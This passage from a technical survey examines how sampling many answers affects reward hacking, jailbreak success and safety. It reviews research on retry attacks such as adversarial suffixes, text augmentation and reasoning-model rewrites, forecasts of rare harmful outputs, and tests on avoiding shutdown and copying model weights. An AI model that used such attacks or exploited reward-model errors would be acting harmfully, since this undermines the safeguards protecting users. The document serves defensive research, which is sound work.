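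Choosing $n$ to balance the two terms gives best-of-n a shortfall that scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The smallest shortfall any method could guarantee scales as $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Ignoring coverage and constants, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the shortfall is 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for the best possible method.

Best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible when no answer's ratio under $\pi^*$ is much larger than the average ratio $C$. The 5% example meets this condition because the ratio is 20 for every correct answer, and a small multiple of 20 draws would be enough. The condition fails when the average ratio is modest but a few rare answers have very large ones. The developer then needs a large $n$ to find those answers but a small $n$ to avoid the reward model's errors. The right $n$ also differs between requests, and developers usually know neither $C$ nor $\varepsilon$.

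### Drawing more answers without chasing the reward

Developers could retrain the model for best-of-n, as InfAlign does, but Huang and colleagues change only the selection rule. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer a weight of

$$w(y) = \max\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - c}{\beta},\ 0\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses and $c$ is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. The program draws $n$ answers and calculates the cutoff from their scores. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

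No answer can become more than $(1-c)/\beta$ times as likely, however many the program draws. Drawing more only brings the result closer to the intended distribution. In the example with the 1% flaw, a cutoff of 0.8 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.022. The rule then returns a flawed answer 9% of the time and reaches an average true quality of 0.85, whether the program draws 100 answers or 10,000. Best-of-n does almost as well with ten answers but far worse with 100.

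The rule replaces the usual KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. This penalty depends on the square of how much more likely each answer becomes, so it discourages large increases more strongly. With the right $\beta$, the rule matches the lowest shortfall any method could guarantee, up to a constant. The right $\beta$ again depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, so developers still have to tune it. But the harm from a poor choice is limited, because drawing more answers can't push quality below a fixed floor.

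Huang and colleagues tested both rules on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice mathematics and chemistry (MMLU), and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for each rule with a budget of 8,192 answers per problem, relative to single answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
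|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n with 8,192 answers did worse on GSM8K than a single answer. The pessimistic rule prevented this loss, which is the only clear difference in the table. The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other benchmarks, so most of the other differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because it used the best $\beta$ for each case while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because these answers are simply right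 or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does well in that case. The two rules might differ more on graded qualities such as helpfulness.

### When to trust high rewards

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution differs between requests and that developers can estimate it from the scores. They describe the top of the score distribution with a tail index $\kappa$. If scores run from 0 to 1, the share of answers within $g$ of the maximum is about $g^{1/\kappa}$. When $\kappa = 0.25$, which they call light-tailed, about one answer in 10,000 scores within 0.1 of the maximum. When $\kappa = 4$, which they call heavy-tailed, about 56% do.

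When high scores are rare, a cautious rule will seldom return one, and aggressive selection distorts the model's distribution only mildly. When high scores are common, the error term in their bound grows without limit as an exponential weighting becomes more aggressive, but stays bounded for a linear one. They therefore recommend aggressive selection for light tails and cautious selection for heavy ones. Their method weights each answer by

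$$w(y) = \Big[1 + (q-1)\,\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\tau}\Big]^{1/(q-1)}, \qquad q = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. As $q$ approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in ordinary KL-penalised tuning, and at $q = 2$ they are linear. The estimate $\hat\kappa$ comes from the highest-scoring $\sqrt{n}$ or so of the $n$ answers drawn. They set $\kappa_0$ to the median estimate across requests, so a typical request gets $q = 1.5$.

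Hsu and colleagues drew between one and 1,024 answers from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on the same three benchmarks. They also tested a smaller model on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, with a second reward model in place of human judges. As the number of answers $n$ grew, best-of-n typically improved true quality and then reduced it, while the pessimistic rule levelled off early. Their adaptive rule reached higher peaks than the pessimistic rule and avoided the later decline seen with best-of-n.

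The paper's formula for the pessimistic rule may partly explain the early levelling-off. It has no cutoff, so the weights can't concentrate on the best few answers. If the experiments used the formula as written, they tested a more conservative rule than the one Huang and colleagues proposed.

The tail index also describes only how the scores are distributed, not whether they are correct. A request with many excellent answers could have the same $\kappa$ as one where many answers share a flaw that the reward model overrates. Caution does little harm on the first request, since any of the top answers will do. On the second, it helps only if enough answers without the flaw remain. The estimate of $\kappa$ is noisy with fewer than 50 answers, which limits its use for developers who draw 8 or 16.

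### Retrying until an answer is harmful

For a hostile user, let $p$ be the probability that one answer to a particular request is harmful. If the attempts are independent, all $n$ answers are safe with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the user gets at least one harmful answer with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The attack success rate within $n$ tries is the average of this quantity over all the requests in a test. Two models with the same average $p$ can have different success rates. For example, two models might each give harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests when asked once. If the first model fails 1% of the time on every request, 63% of requests will produce a harmful answer within 100 tries. If the second always fails on one request in 100 and never on the others, its rate stays at 1% however often the user tries.

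These two models are the extremes. The curve $1-(1-p)^n$ flattens as $p$ rises, so for a given average $p$, differences between requests can only lower the failure rate. The rate at 100 tries also can't be lower than the rate at one. A 1% failure rate on a single-answer test is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 63% at 100 tries.

Real models fall in between. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt on every test case had the same 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 99% within 24 attempts, so some test cases must have been far more resistant than others.

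Drawing many answers can also erase the benefit of safety training. Suppose that training cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 50% to 10% on every request. After eight tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.6% without the training and 57% with it, so the gap is still more than 40 points. After 50 tries, the chance is nearly 100% without the training and 99.5% with it.

### Forecasting a thousand tries from a hundred

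Developers can't make thousands of attempts at every request they want to test, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from fewer. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the requests on which a model rarely fails matter most to the forecast. Requests with failure rates of 25% and 75% will both almost certainly produce a failure within 100 tries, so telling them apart doesn't improve the forecast. Their method makes more attempts at the requests that have produced the fewest failures. It then fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1, to the failure rates.

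The beta method's forecasts came closest to the measured success rates in tests on harmful requests, mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. The common alternative, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about harmful requests. If the failure rates follow a beta distribution, the share of requests that have not yet failed after $n$ tries shrinks roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is small when many requests have failure rates near zero. Making ten times as many tries reduces the share that has not failed to about 40% of its previous value if $\alpha = 0.4$, and to about 10% if $\alpha = 1$. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a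 small $\alpha$ makes risk grow rapidly, which contradicts their formula.) To forecast the share that will not have failed after 1,000 tries, they multiply the share measured after 100 tries by $(100/1000)^\alpha$.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack. ADV-LLM adds a suffix written by a specially trained model, text augmentation randomly changes letters and capitalization, and Jailbreak-R1 uses a reasoning model to rewrite the request. The simple forecast in the table treats each request's observed failure rate as its true rate, so a request that never failed in 100 tries is predicted never to fail. The figures are attack success rates at 1,000 tries, as judged by one of two classifiers.

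| Attack | Model | Measured | Simple forecast | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Over 99.9% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

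Across both classifiers, the beta forecast was off by 1.7 percentage points on average, and the simple forecast by 12.0. Nine of the 12 beta forecasts were too low, one of them by six points. In a safety test, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, text augmentation succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on the first try but overtook it by the 15th. A developer who compared the two attacks on single answers would therefore have underestimated the risk of text augmentation from attackers who can try many times.

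The classifier's errors also accumulate. If it wrongly labels one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, then after 1,000 tries it will have flagged at least one answer for 63% of the requests that the model always answers safely. Feng and colleagues count a try as successful whenever the classifier labels the answer harmful, so some of the successes they measure at 1,000 tries may be classifier errors.

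Forecasts for much larger numbers of tries depend on the assumed distribution. Under a beta distribution, every request eventually fails. If a model never fails on some requests, the curve levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for that case. But 100 tries can hardly distinguish a request that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 tries on average, because 99% of the time the latter would also show no failures. In 10,000 tries, it would fail at least once 63% of the time.

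The formulas also assume that attempts are independent. Attackers who learn from each refusal may succeed sooner, so a forecast based on repeated sampling probably understates what they can achieve.

### Rare failures across many requests

A widely used model produces an enormous number of answers even if nobody retries. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, observe that failures almost impossible to see in testing will therefore occur regularly after release. With $m$ different requests, the chance of at least one failure is

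$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_i)$$

If 100,000 requests each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude models and likewise found that the overall risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce the harmful output.

Their main forecast is for the most dangerous request among many. They measure $p$ for each of 100 to 1,000 test requests and convert it to $-\log(-\log p)$. Near the top of the distribution, this value rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it.

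In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for information on dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest $p$ among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they predicted whether the worst request would produce useful instructions more than half the time, and were correct in 75% of cases.

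They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered these under up to 100,000 different system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on the questions that matter most to a developer, where no prompt in the small test had raised that probability above one half. Like Gema and colleagues' questionnaires, these tests measure the model's answers rather than its actions.

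These forecasts require test requests that resemble the ones users will send. They also take a lot of computation when failures are very rare. A developer would have to draw about three million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure even once. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by shifting the sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem likely, based on the model's internal activations, to end in the failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling.

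### Choosing the safest of eight answers

A developer can also make a model safer by selecting among its answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models to imitate the safety reasoning of larger ones and then drew eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests that got a harmful answer on a single draw, more than half of the eight answers were safe, so a good selector would have had safe answers to choose from.

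Their selector uses the observation that harmful answers tend to resemble what the model would have written before safety training. It compares the activations of the trained and original models at the last token of each answer and returns the answer where they differ most. The table below shows the change in attack success rate relative to single answers, averaged over 42 combinations of teacher and student. It also includes a selector that returns the answer with the highest model confidence, which had worked on mathematics problems.

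| Selector | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least like the original model | −28% | −31% | −35% |
| Most confident answer | +46% | +76% | +87% |

These changes are relative, so a 35% reduction would lower an attack success rate of 20% to 13%. In models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, the reductions were 22%, 35% and 48%. Choosing among answers can therefore restore some safety, but the wrong selector makes the same model much more dangerous.

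Safety improved, but scores fell by about 8% on GSM8K and 11% on MMLU, which is more than the "minimal loss" that Pathmanathan and Huang describe. They measured usefulness with mathematics and general knowledge, so the results don't show whether the selector also returns more refusals of harmless requests. Some of the safety gain could come from a general preference for refusals.

The selector gave almost no protection against an attacker who revised the request after each failure. Attack success fell from 68% to 66% on one model and stayed at 18% on another.

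Hostile users can retry against a system that already selects among answers, so both their retries and the system's selection affect how often they succeed. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on every request, and a selector cuts that by a third. A user who tries 100 times would then succeed on 49% of requests instead of 63%. A perfect selector would let a harmful answer through only if all eight answers were harmful. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, that would almost never happen. If each had a 50% chance, it would happen about once in 256 tries, and a user who tried 100 times would still succeed on about a third of requests.

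## Training with the deployment budget in mind

Developers often know roughly how a model will run after release, for instance that users will receive the best of four answers or that reasoning will stop at about 500 tokens. They can train for those conditions instead of relying on ordinary tuning to carry over. This usually improves results at the budget they trained for, but the benefit shrinks as the actual budget moves away from it. The evidence is strongest for budgets set by the number of answers. For reasoning length and video sampling, researchers have reported gains but have hardly tested how well those gains hold at other budgets.

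### Tuning for the answer that users receive

Ordinary preference tuning improves a model's single answers. InfAlign instead aims to improve the answer left after an inference procedure T, such as best-of-n:

$$\max_{\pi}\ W_T(\pi \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$W_T$ is the tuned model's win rate against the untuned model after both are run through T. Balashankar and colleagues count how often the tuned model's final answer scores higher, with a tie counting as half a win. The KL penalty still compares the models' single answers. They chose this because an attacker may draw many answers to find a harmful one while other people use the same weights in ordinary ways, and the penalty protects the model's abilities for those people.

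They prove that ordinary KL-penalised training can solve this problem if the developer changes the reward. The proof is short. Training on a reward $R$ gives a model proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$, so if $\pi^*$ is the best model for the new objective, the reward $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ leads to it. That doesn't help in practice, because a developer who could write down this reward would already have $\pi^*$. A further result is more useful:

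$$R(x,y) = \frac{\partial W_T}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)}\bigg|_{\pi=\pi^*}$$

An answer's reward is the rate at which the final win rate would rise if the model gave that answer slightly more often. When users receive one ordinary answer, the reward is the share of the untuned model's answers that the answer beats. For other inference procedures, the reward also depends on the tuned model, and solving for both together takes too much computation for a real language model. Balashankar and colleagues therefore approximate the solution in three steps.

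### Calibrate, transform and train

The developer starts by calibrating the reward. For each training prompt, the untuned model writes 100 answers and the reward model scores them. The calibrated reward $u$ of any new answer is the share of those 100 that it beats. A raw score of 3 might be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another, and calibration puts both on the same scale. Apart from ties, the untuned model's answers always spread evenly over this scale, so the developer can use one transformation for every prompt. With 100 answers, all the calibrated rewards for a prompt are within 0.14 of their exact values at least 95% of the time. Calibration took about 29% of the total training time.

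The developer then replaces $u$ with a transformed reward $\Phi(u)$ that suits the deployment procedure. For best-of-n and worst-of-n, the ideal transformations are

$$\Phi_{\text{best}}(u) = -n^2\int_u^1 F(v)^{n-1}\,v^{n-1}\,dv$$

$$\Phi_{\text{worst}}(u) = -n^2\int_u^1 (1-F(v))^{n-1}(1-v)^{n-1}\,dv$$

where $F(v)$ is the share of the tuned model's answers with a calibrated reward below $v$. Calibration makes it possible to find these curves without a language model, by repeated calculation on a toy model whose "answers" are just numbers between 0 and 1. Balashankar and colleagues found that simple exponentials did almost as well: $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4 and $-e^{-10u}$ for worst-of-4. With $e^{10u}$, 63% of the reward's range lies within the top tenth of answers. With $-e^{-10u}$, 63% lies within the bottom tenth.

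Finally, the developer runs ordinary reinforcement learning with $\Phi(u)$ as the reward and the usual KL penalty.

An example shows why the two procedures need such different rewards. Suppose an untuned model gives a bad answer 20% of the time, an ordinary one 60% and an excellent one 20%. A developer could turn a sixth of the ordinary answers into excellent ones, or half of the bad answers into ordinary ones. Either change moves ten percentage points of probability. The table gives the resulting win rates over the untuned model.

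| Change | One answer | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excellent answers (20% to 30%) | 54% | 58.5% | 50.1% |
| Fewer bad answers (20% to 10%) | 54% | 50.0% | 62.3% |

The untuned model produces at least one excellent answer in four tries 59% of the time. Making excellent answers more common raises this to 76%. Removing bad answers hardly affects the best of four, because four answers are almost never all bad. But if an attacker keeps the worst of four, halving the number of bad answers cuts the chance that at least one is bad from 59% to 34%, while adding excellent answers leaves it at 59%. A developer who tested only single answers would rate the two tuned models equally.

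### What InfAlign gained

Balashankar and colleagues tuned PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on raw reward scores and with three methods (IPO, BonBon and BOND) designed to maximise the single-answer win rate. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the answers. Its judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time, roughly as often as human raters agree with one another on these tasks.

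Compared with the best of the other methods, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries, and the worst-of-4 win rate was up to 5% higher for harmlessness. Some of the advantage probably came from calibration, because the calibrated method did better on both dialogue tasks even with no transformation and a single answer. Calibrated reward models were also more accurate than uncalibrated ones in a test with a misleading cue. The researchers put a stock phrase at the start of every preferred training answer, then moved it to the worse answers for testing.

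The harmlessness result is weaker evidence about safety than it may appear. A win means the tuned model's worst answer was better than the untuned model's, but both could still be harmful. A win rate also doesn't show whether the tuned model refuses harmless requests more often.

### When n differs from the n used in training

On the helpfulness task, Balashankar and colleagues tested models at n = 2, 4 and 32. The reward $e^{5u}$ was better for best-of-2 and $e^{10u}$ was better for best-of-4, as their calculations had predicted. Models tuned with either reward beat all the other methods at each n. Their method also worked when sampling stopped at the first answer to score above the untuned model's 85th percentile, or after 32 tries. Accounting for selection during training therefore helped even when the transformation didn't match n exactly.

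Their formulas also show how the cost of a mismatch grows. If the KL penalty is strong, the tuned model stays close to the original and $F(v)$ is close to $v$. The ideal rewards then become proportional to $u^{2n-1}$ for best-of-n and $-(1-u)^{2n-1}$ for worst-of-n. In this limit, the gain in win rate for a given KL divergence is proportional to the correlation between the reward used in training and the ideal reward for deployment. A model tuned for best-of-m and deployed with best-of-n therefore gets

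$$\frac{\sqrt{(4m-1)(4n-1)}}{2m+2n-1}$$

of the largest gain possible at n. The same formula applies to two worst-of-n procedures. The table shows this share for several combinations, including those that pair best-of-n with worst-of-n.

| Tuned for | Used for one answer | Best of 4 | Best of 32 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 100% | 75% | 30% | 75% |
| Best of 4 | 75% | 100% | 61% | 31% |
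| Best of 32 | 30% | 61% | 100% | 10% |
| Worst of 4 | 75% | 31% | 10% | 100% |

A small mismatch between the n used in tuning and the n used at deployment loses little of the possible gain, and a model tuned for best-of-4 still gets 93% of it at best-of-2. Large mismatches lose much more, and ordinary tuning falls behind quickly as n grows. Consistent with this, the experiments found a larger advantage over the other methods on best-of-n at n = 32 than at n = 4. Tuning for best-of-32 gives hardly any protection against a user who retries four times, because it puts so little weight on the worst answers.

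These percentages assume that the reward model ranks answers correctly, that ties are rare and that tuning changes the model only slightly. Refusals break the second assumption because many refusals of the same request are equally safe. The table is therefore a better guide to how mismatch grows than to the loss in any particular model.

### Right-or-wrong answers

The clearest measurements of a mismatched n come from mathematics. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, tuned models for the case where a checker looks at N attempts and one correct attempt is enough. They give each training problem a weight that depends on $p$, the model's current chance of solving it:

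$$w = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

With N = 1, every problem gets a weight of 1, which is ordinary fine-tuning. With N = 64, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 0.72, but one it solves half the time gets almost no weight, because 64 attempts would nearly always include a correct one.

They tuned Mistral-7B for several values of N, then tested each version with different numbers of attempts. The table shows the share of MATH benchmark problems with at least one correct attempt.

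| Tuned for | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt (ordinary fine-tuning) | 15.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| 4 attempts | 15.2% | 30.5% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| 16 attempts | 14.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| 64 attempts | 13.5% | 28.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the version tuned for 64 attempts scored 7.8 points higher at 64 attempts, slightly lower at four, and 2.3 points lower at one. Tuning for 16 was a good compromise, keeping 82% of the gain at 64 attempts and losing only 1.3 points at one. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so any one of the single-attempt losses could be chance, but the losses grow steadily with the number of attempts the model was tuned for.

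Other work shows the same pattern. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that tuning Llama and Qwen models for four attempts instead of two lowered their average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks but raised their success rate with 256 attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that models tuned for single attempts fall further short of what is possible as the number of attempts grows.

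Tuning for many attempts can make single attempts worse, even though raising the chance of a correct attempt on any one problem improves the results for both one attempt and 64. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) traces this conflict to differences between problems. Tuning for many attempts gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, and because all problems share the same network, changes that help with the hard ones can hurt performance on the others.

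Training at the exact deployment budget isn't always best. When Ousherovitch and Tewari tuned models for majority voting, the version tuned for 16 votes scored highest at every vote count they tested. With 64 votes, it got 26.2% of problems right, compared with 24.9% for the version tuned for 64. That difference is within the margin of error, but they point out that for some procedures the training signal gets noisier as the inference budget N grows, which could cancel the benefit of a closer match.

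### Putting the reasoning length in the prompt

A developer can also train a model for many reasoning lengths by stating the length in the prompt. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* applies this to safety training. The researchers started with two models, of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, already trained to keep to a requested length on mathematics problems. They added "Think for n tokens" to each prompt in a safety dataset, with n chosen at random between 0 and 4,000. The reward combined a safety verdict from Llama Guard 3, an automatic classifier, with a penalty for missing the requested length.

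The models were tested at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens on 60 adversarial prompts from StrongREJECT. Safety training improved the results, and the trained models gave more safe answers as their reasoning got longer, but at 512 tokens only 40% of answers were safe. Training at every length therefore didn't make the models equally safe at each one, and a developer who offered a 512-token setting would still be offering a less safe product than one who offered 3,600 tokens.

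The researchers also stored the weights less precisely, which makes each token faster to generate. With 4-bit weights, the share of safe answers at 512 tokens fell from 40% to 10%, or from 24 of the 60 prompts to six. With 8-bit weights it fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four prompts, which could be chance. Rounding changes the weights as well as the inference budget, but developers round weights for the same reason they reduce the budget. They might use the time saved for longer reasoning. In the one comparison of this kind for the smaller model, 1,024 tokens at full precision took about 15 seconds and was 1.4 points safer than 2,048 tokens at 8 bits, which took about 19 seconds.

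The study can't show how much the random lengths contributed, because no model received the same safety training at a single length. The same classifier supplied the training reward and graded the test answers, so the models may have learned to fit its quirks. The researchers didn't measure over-refusal, and every test length was within the training range.

### Matching the noise levels in a video model

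Preference tuning of a video model can also miss its deployment conditions. Diffusion-DPO usually trains at noise levels from the whole range, although a sampler stops at only some of them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-APO*, choose training levels near the ones that the sampler will visit. They start with evenly spaced values $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 and shift them towards higher noise, much as practical samplers do:

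$$\tilde\sigma = \frac{s\,\sigma}{1+(s-1)\,\sigma}$$

The shift $s$ varies at random between 3 and 6. With $s = 5$, the noise level halfway through the steps is still 0.83. Each chosen level is then moved by a small random amount so that the model doesn't adapt to one fixed set of levels.

Human raters looked for visible distortion in videos made from 400 test prompts. They found it in 21% of videos from the untuned model, 15% after ordinary Diffusion-DPO and 8% after Diffusion-APO. Both methods had the same computing budget. Removing the random shift and offset raised Diffusion-APO's rate only to 9%.

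It isn't clear that the match with the sampler produced the improvement. Each training update averaged over five noise levels, four from the noisiest fifth of the range and one from the rest, so 80% of the training levels came from that fifth. By the formula above, a sampler with evenly spaced steps takes 43% to 60% of them there, depending on the shift. The method's greater emphasis on high noise, or the steadier updates from averaging over five levels, may explain part of the gain.

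Zhu and colleagues kept the sampling schedule the same throughout, so they didn't test fewer steps. They did reduce the computation in each step by training the network to produce the effect of guidance in one run, which tripled the speed. Distortion rose from 5.0% to 7.0%, then fell to 4.5% after 200 more updates of preference training on the faster model. The initial rise could be chance, since it amounts to only eight of 400 videos. As in few-step reinforcement learning, they tuned the compressed model itself. They also report that models trained with the random shift and offset held up better after this compression, which suggests that some variety in training helps when deployment changes.

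### Letting safety reasoning grow with the request

A developer can train a model to reason more about safety when a request is harder to judge, instead of training for a fixed length. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simplified mathematical model of an attack, in which a prompt is an average of one harmful concept and $k$ harmless ones that disguise it. As $k$ grows, the harmful concept makes up a smaller part of the prompt. Under the paper's assumptions about how a model learns from its own reasoning, the number of safety-related reasoning steps the model needs in order to refuse grows at least in proportion to $k$.

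They also measured how much of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning was about safety. On the simplest attacks, the share was 55% when the model refused and 27% when it complied. On the most complex attacks, the shares were 25% and 6%. Attack success rose from 9% on the simplest attacks to 58% on the most complex. This fits the theory but doesn't show that more safety reasoning causes refusals, because a model that is already going to refuse will probably write more about why it should.

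Their method first teaches a model to begin its reasoning with a separate paragraph about safety. Reinforcement learning then uses two rewards. The first is 1 if that paragraph is as detailed as the request requires, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it isn't about safety at all. The second is 1 if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. The original model, given special instructions, acts as the judge. The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak and over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

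| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% | 15.8% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.7% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

All three models refused more harmless requests, but the increase was small compared with the fall in attack success. Over-refusal might have risen more on harmless requests written in the same elaborate style as the attacks, because these requests are harder to tell apart from harmful ones than the short prompts in XSTest are.

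The reward for the right amount of safety reasoning produced only a small part of the improvement. On Qwen3-1.7B, attack success fell from 70.9% to 36.1% after the initial training, to 22.3% with the reward for final answers alone, and to 15.8% when the safety reasoning reward was added. Near the end of training, the judge still considered the safety paragraph detailed enough in only 22% of that model's responses. Wei and colleagues also tried two attacks that revise a prompt after each failure. These succeeded 17% and 19% of the time on a set of harmful requests that the trained model always refused when asked plainly.

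The main experiments let the models choose how long to reason, so they don't show what a cap on reasoning length would do. Putting the safety paragraph at the start of the reasoning should help, because a cap would usually cut off later reasoning and leave that paragraph intact. Turning reasoning off would remove the safety paragraph too.

### Adding the rules while the model reasons

An operator can also direct a model's reasoning towards safety without retraining it. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) tested this on 1,500 requests in five settings, such as children's stories and travel planning. Each setting had about ten safety rules and ten rules about helpfulness and style. Every model's prompt contained all the rules, but the paper's method, Align3, also steers the reasoning. The model first reasons about the helpfulness rules. When it is about to stop, the operator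 inserts the safety rules and has it revise its plan, then do a final check against all the rules.

The table gives results for Qwen3-14B. The safety score is the share of answers that break no safety rule, and the helpfulness score is the share of relevant helpfulness and style rules that the answers follow. GPT-4.1 judged both.

| Method | Safety | Helpfulness | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
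| No reasoning | 64.3% | 70.6% | 946 |
| No reasoning, best of 15 answers | 64.2% | 75.3% | 14,231 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 70.0% | 73.8% | 1,550 |
| Longer reasoning, no added rules | 70.1% | 73.5% | 1,837 |
| Align3 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 1,832 |

Making the model reason for longer brought no improvement. Align3 used the same number of tokens and raised safety by six points, well beyond the margin of error, without making the answers less helpful, so how the model used the extra tokens mattered more than how many it had. Choosing the best of 15 answers used nearly eight times as many tokens as Align3 and left safety unchanged, probably because the reward model used to choose the best answer gave more weight to good content than to safety, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

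Align3 lets an operator change the rules at any time without retraining the model. But it adds the safety rules near the end of the reasoning, so a strict token limit could stop the model before it reaches them. An operator who sets such a limit would have to reserve a few hundred tokens for the safety steps.

### One known budget or a range

When an operator controls the budget and rarely changes it, as with a fixed number of sampling steps, it makes sense to train only for that budget. When customers choose the effort level or the number of answers, the developer has to decide how much performance to give up at the most common budget for better results at other budgets.

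One model can serve two inference budgets with a fairly small loss at each. In the strong-penalty limit of InfAlign, a developer who needs both single answers and best-of-32 could tune for best-of-5 and get 69% of the largest possible gain on single answers and 67% on best-of-32. Training on the sum of the two ideal rewards, scaled to have equal variance, would give 81% on each. A combined reward for best-of-4 and worst-of-4 also gets 81% on each, while a model tuned for only one of them gets 31% on the other.

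Telling the model its budget could avoid this compromise, because the model can learn to behave differently at each one. Length-conditioned training does this for reasoning, although short reasoning remained less safe. This approach can't work for retries, because attackers choose how many times to try and have no reason to reveal the number. In the same limit, a model tuned for worst-of-4 would get 37% of the possible protection against 100 tries, compared with 17% for a model tuned on single answers.

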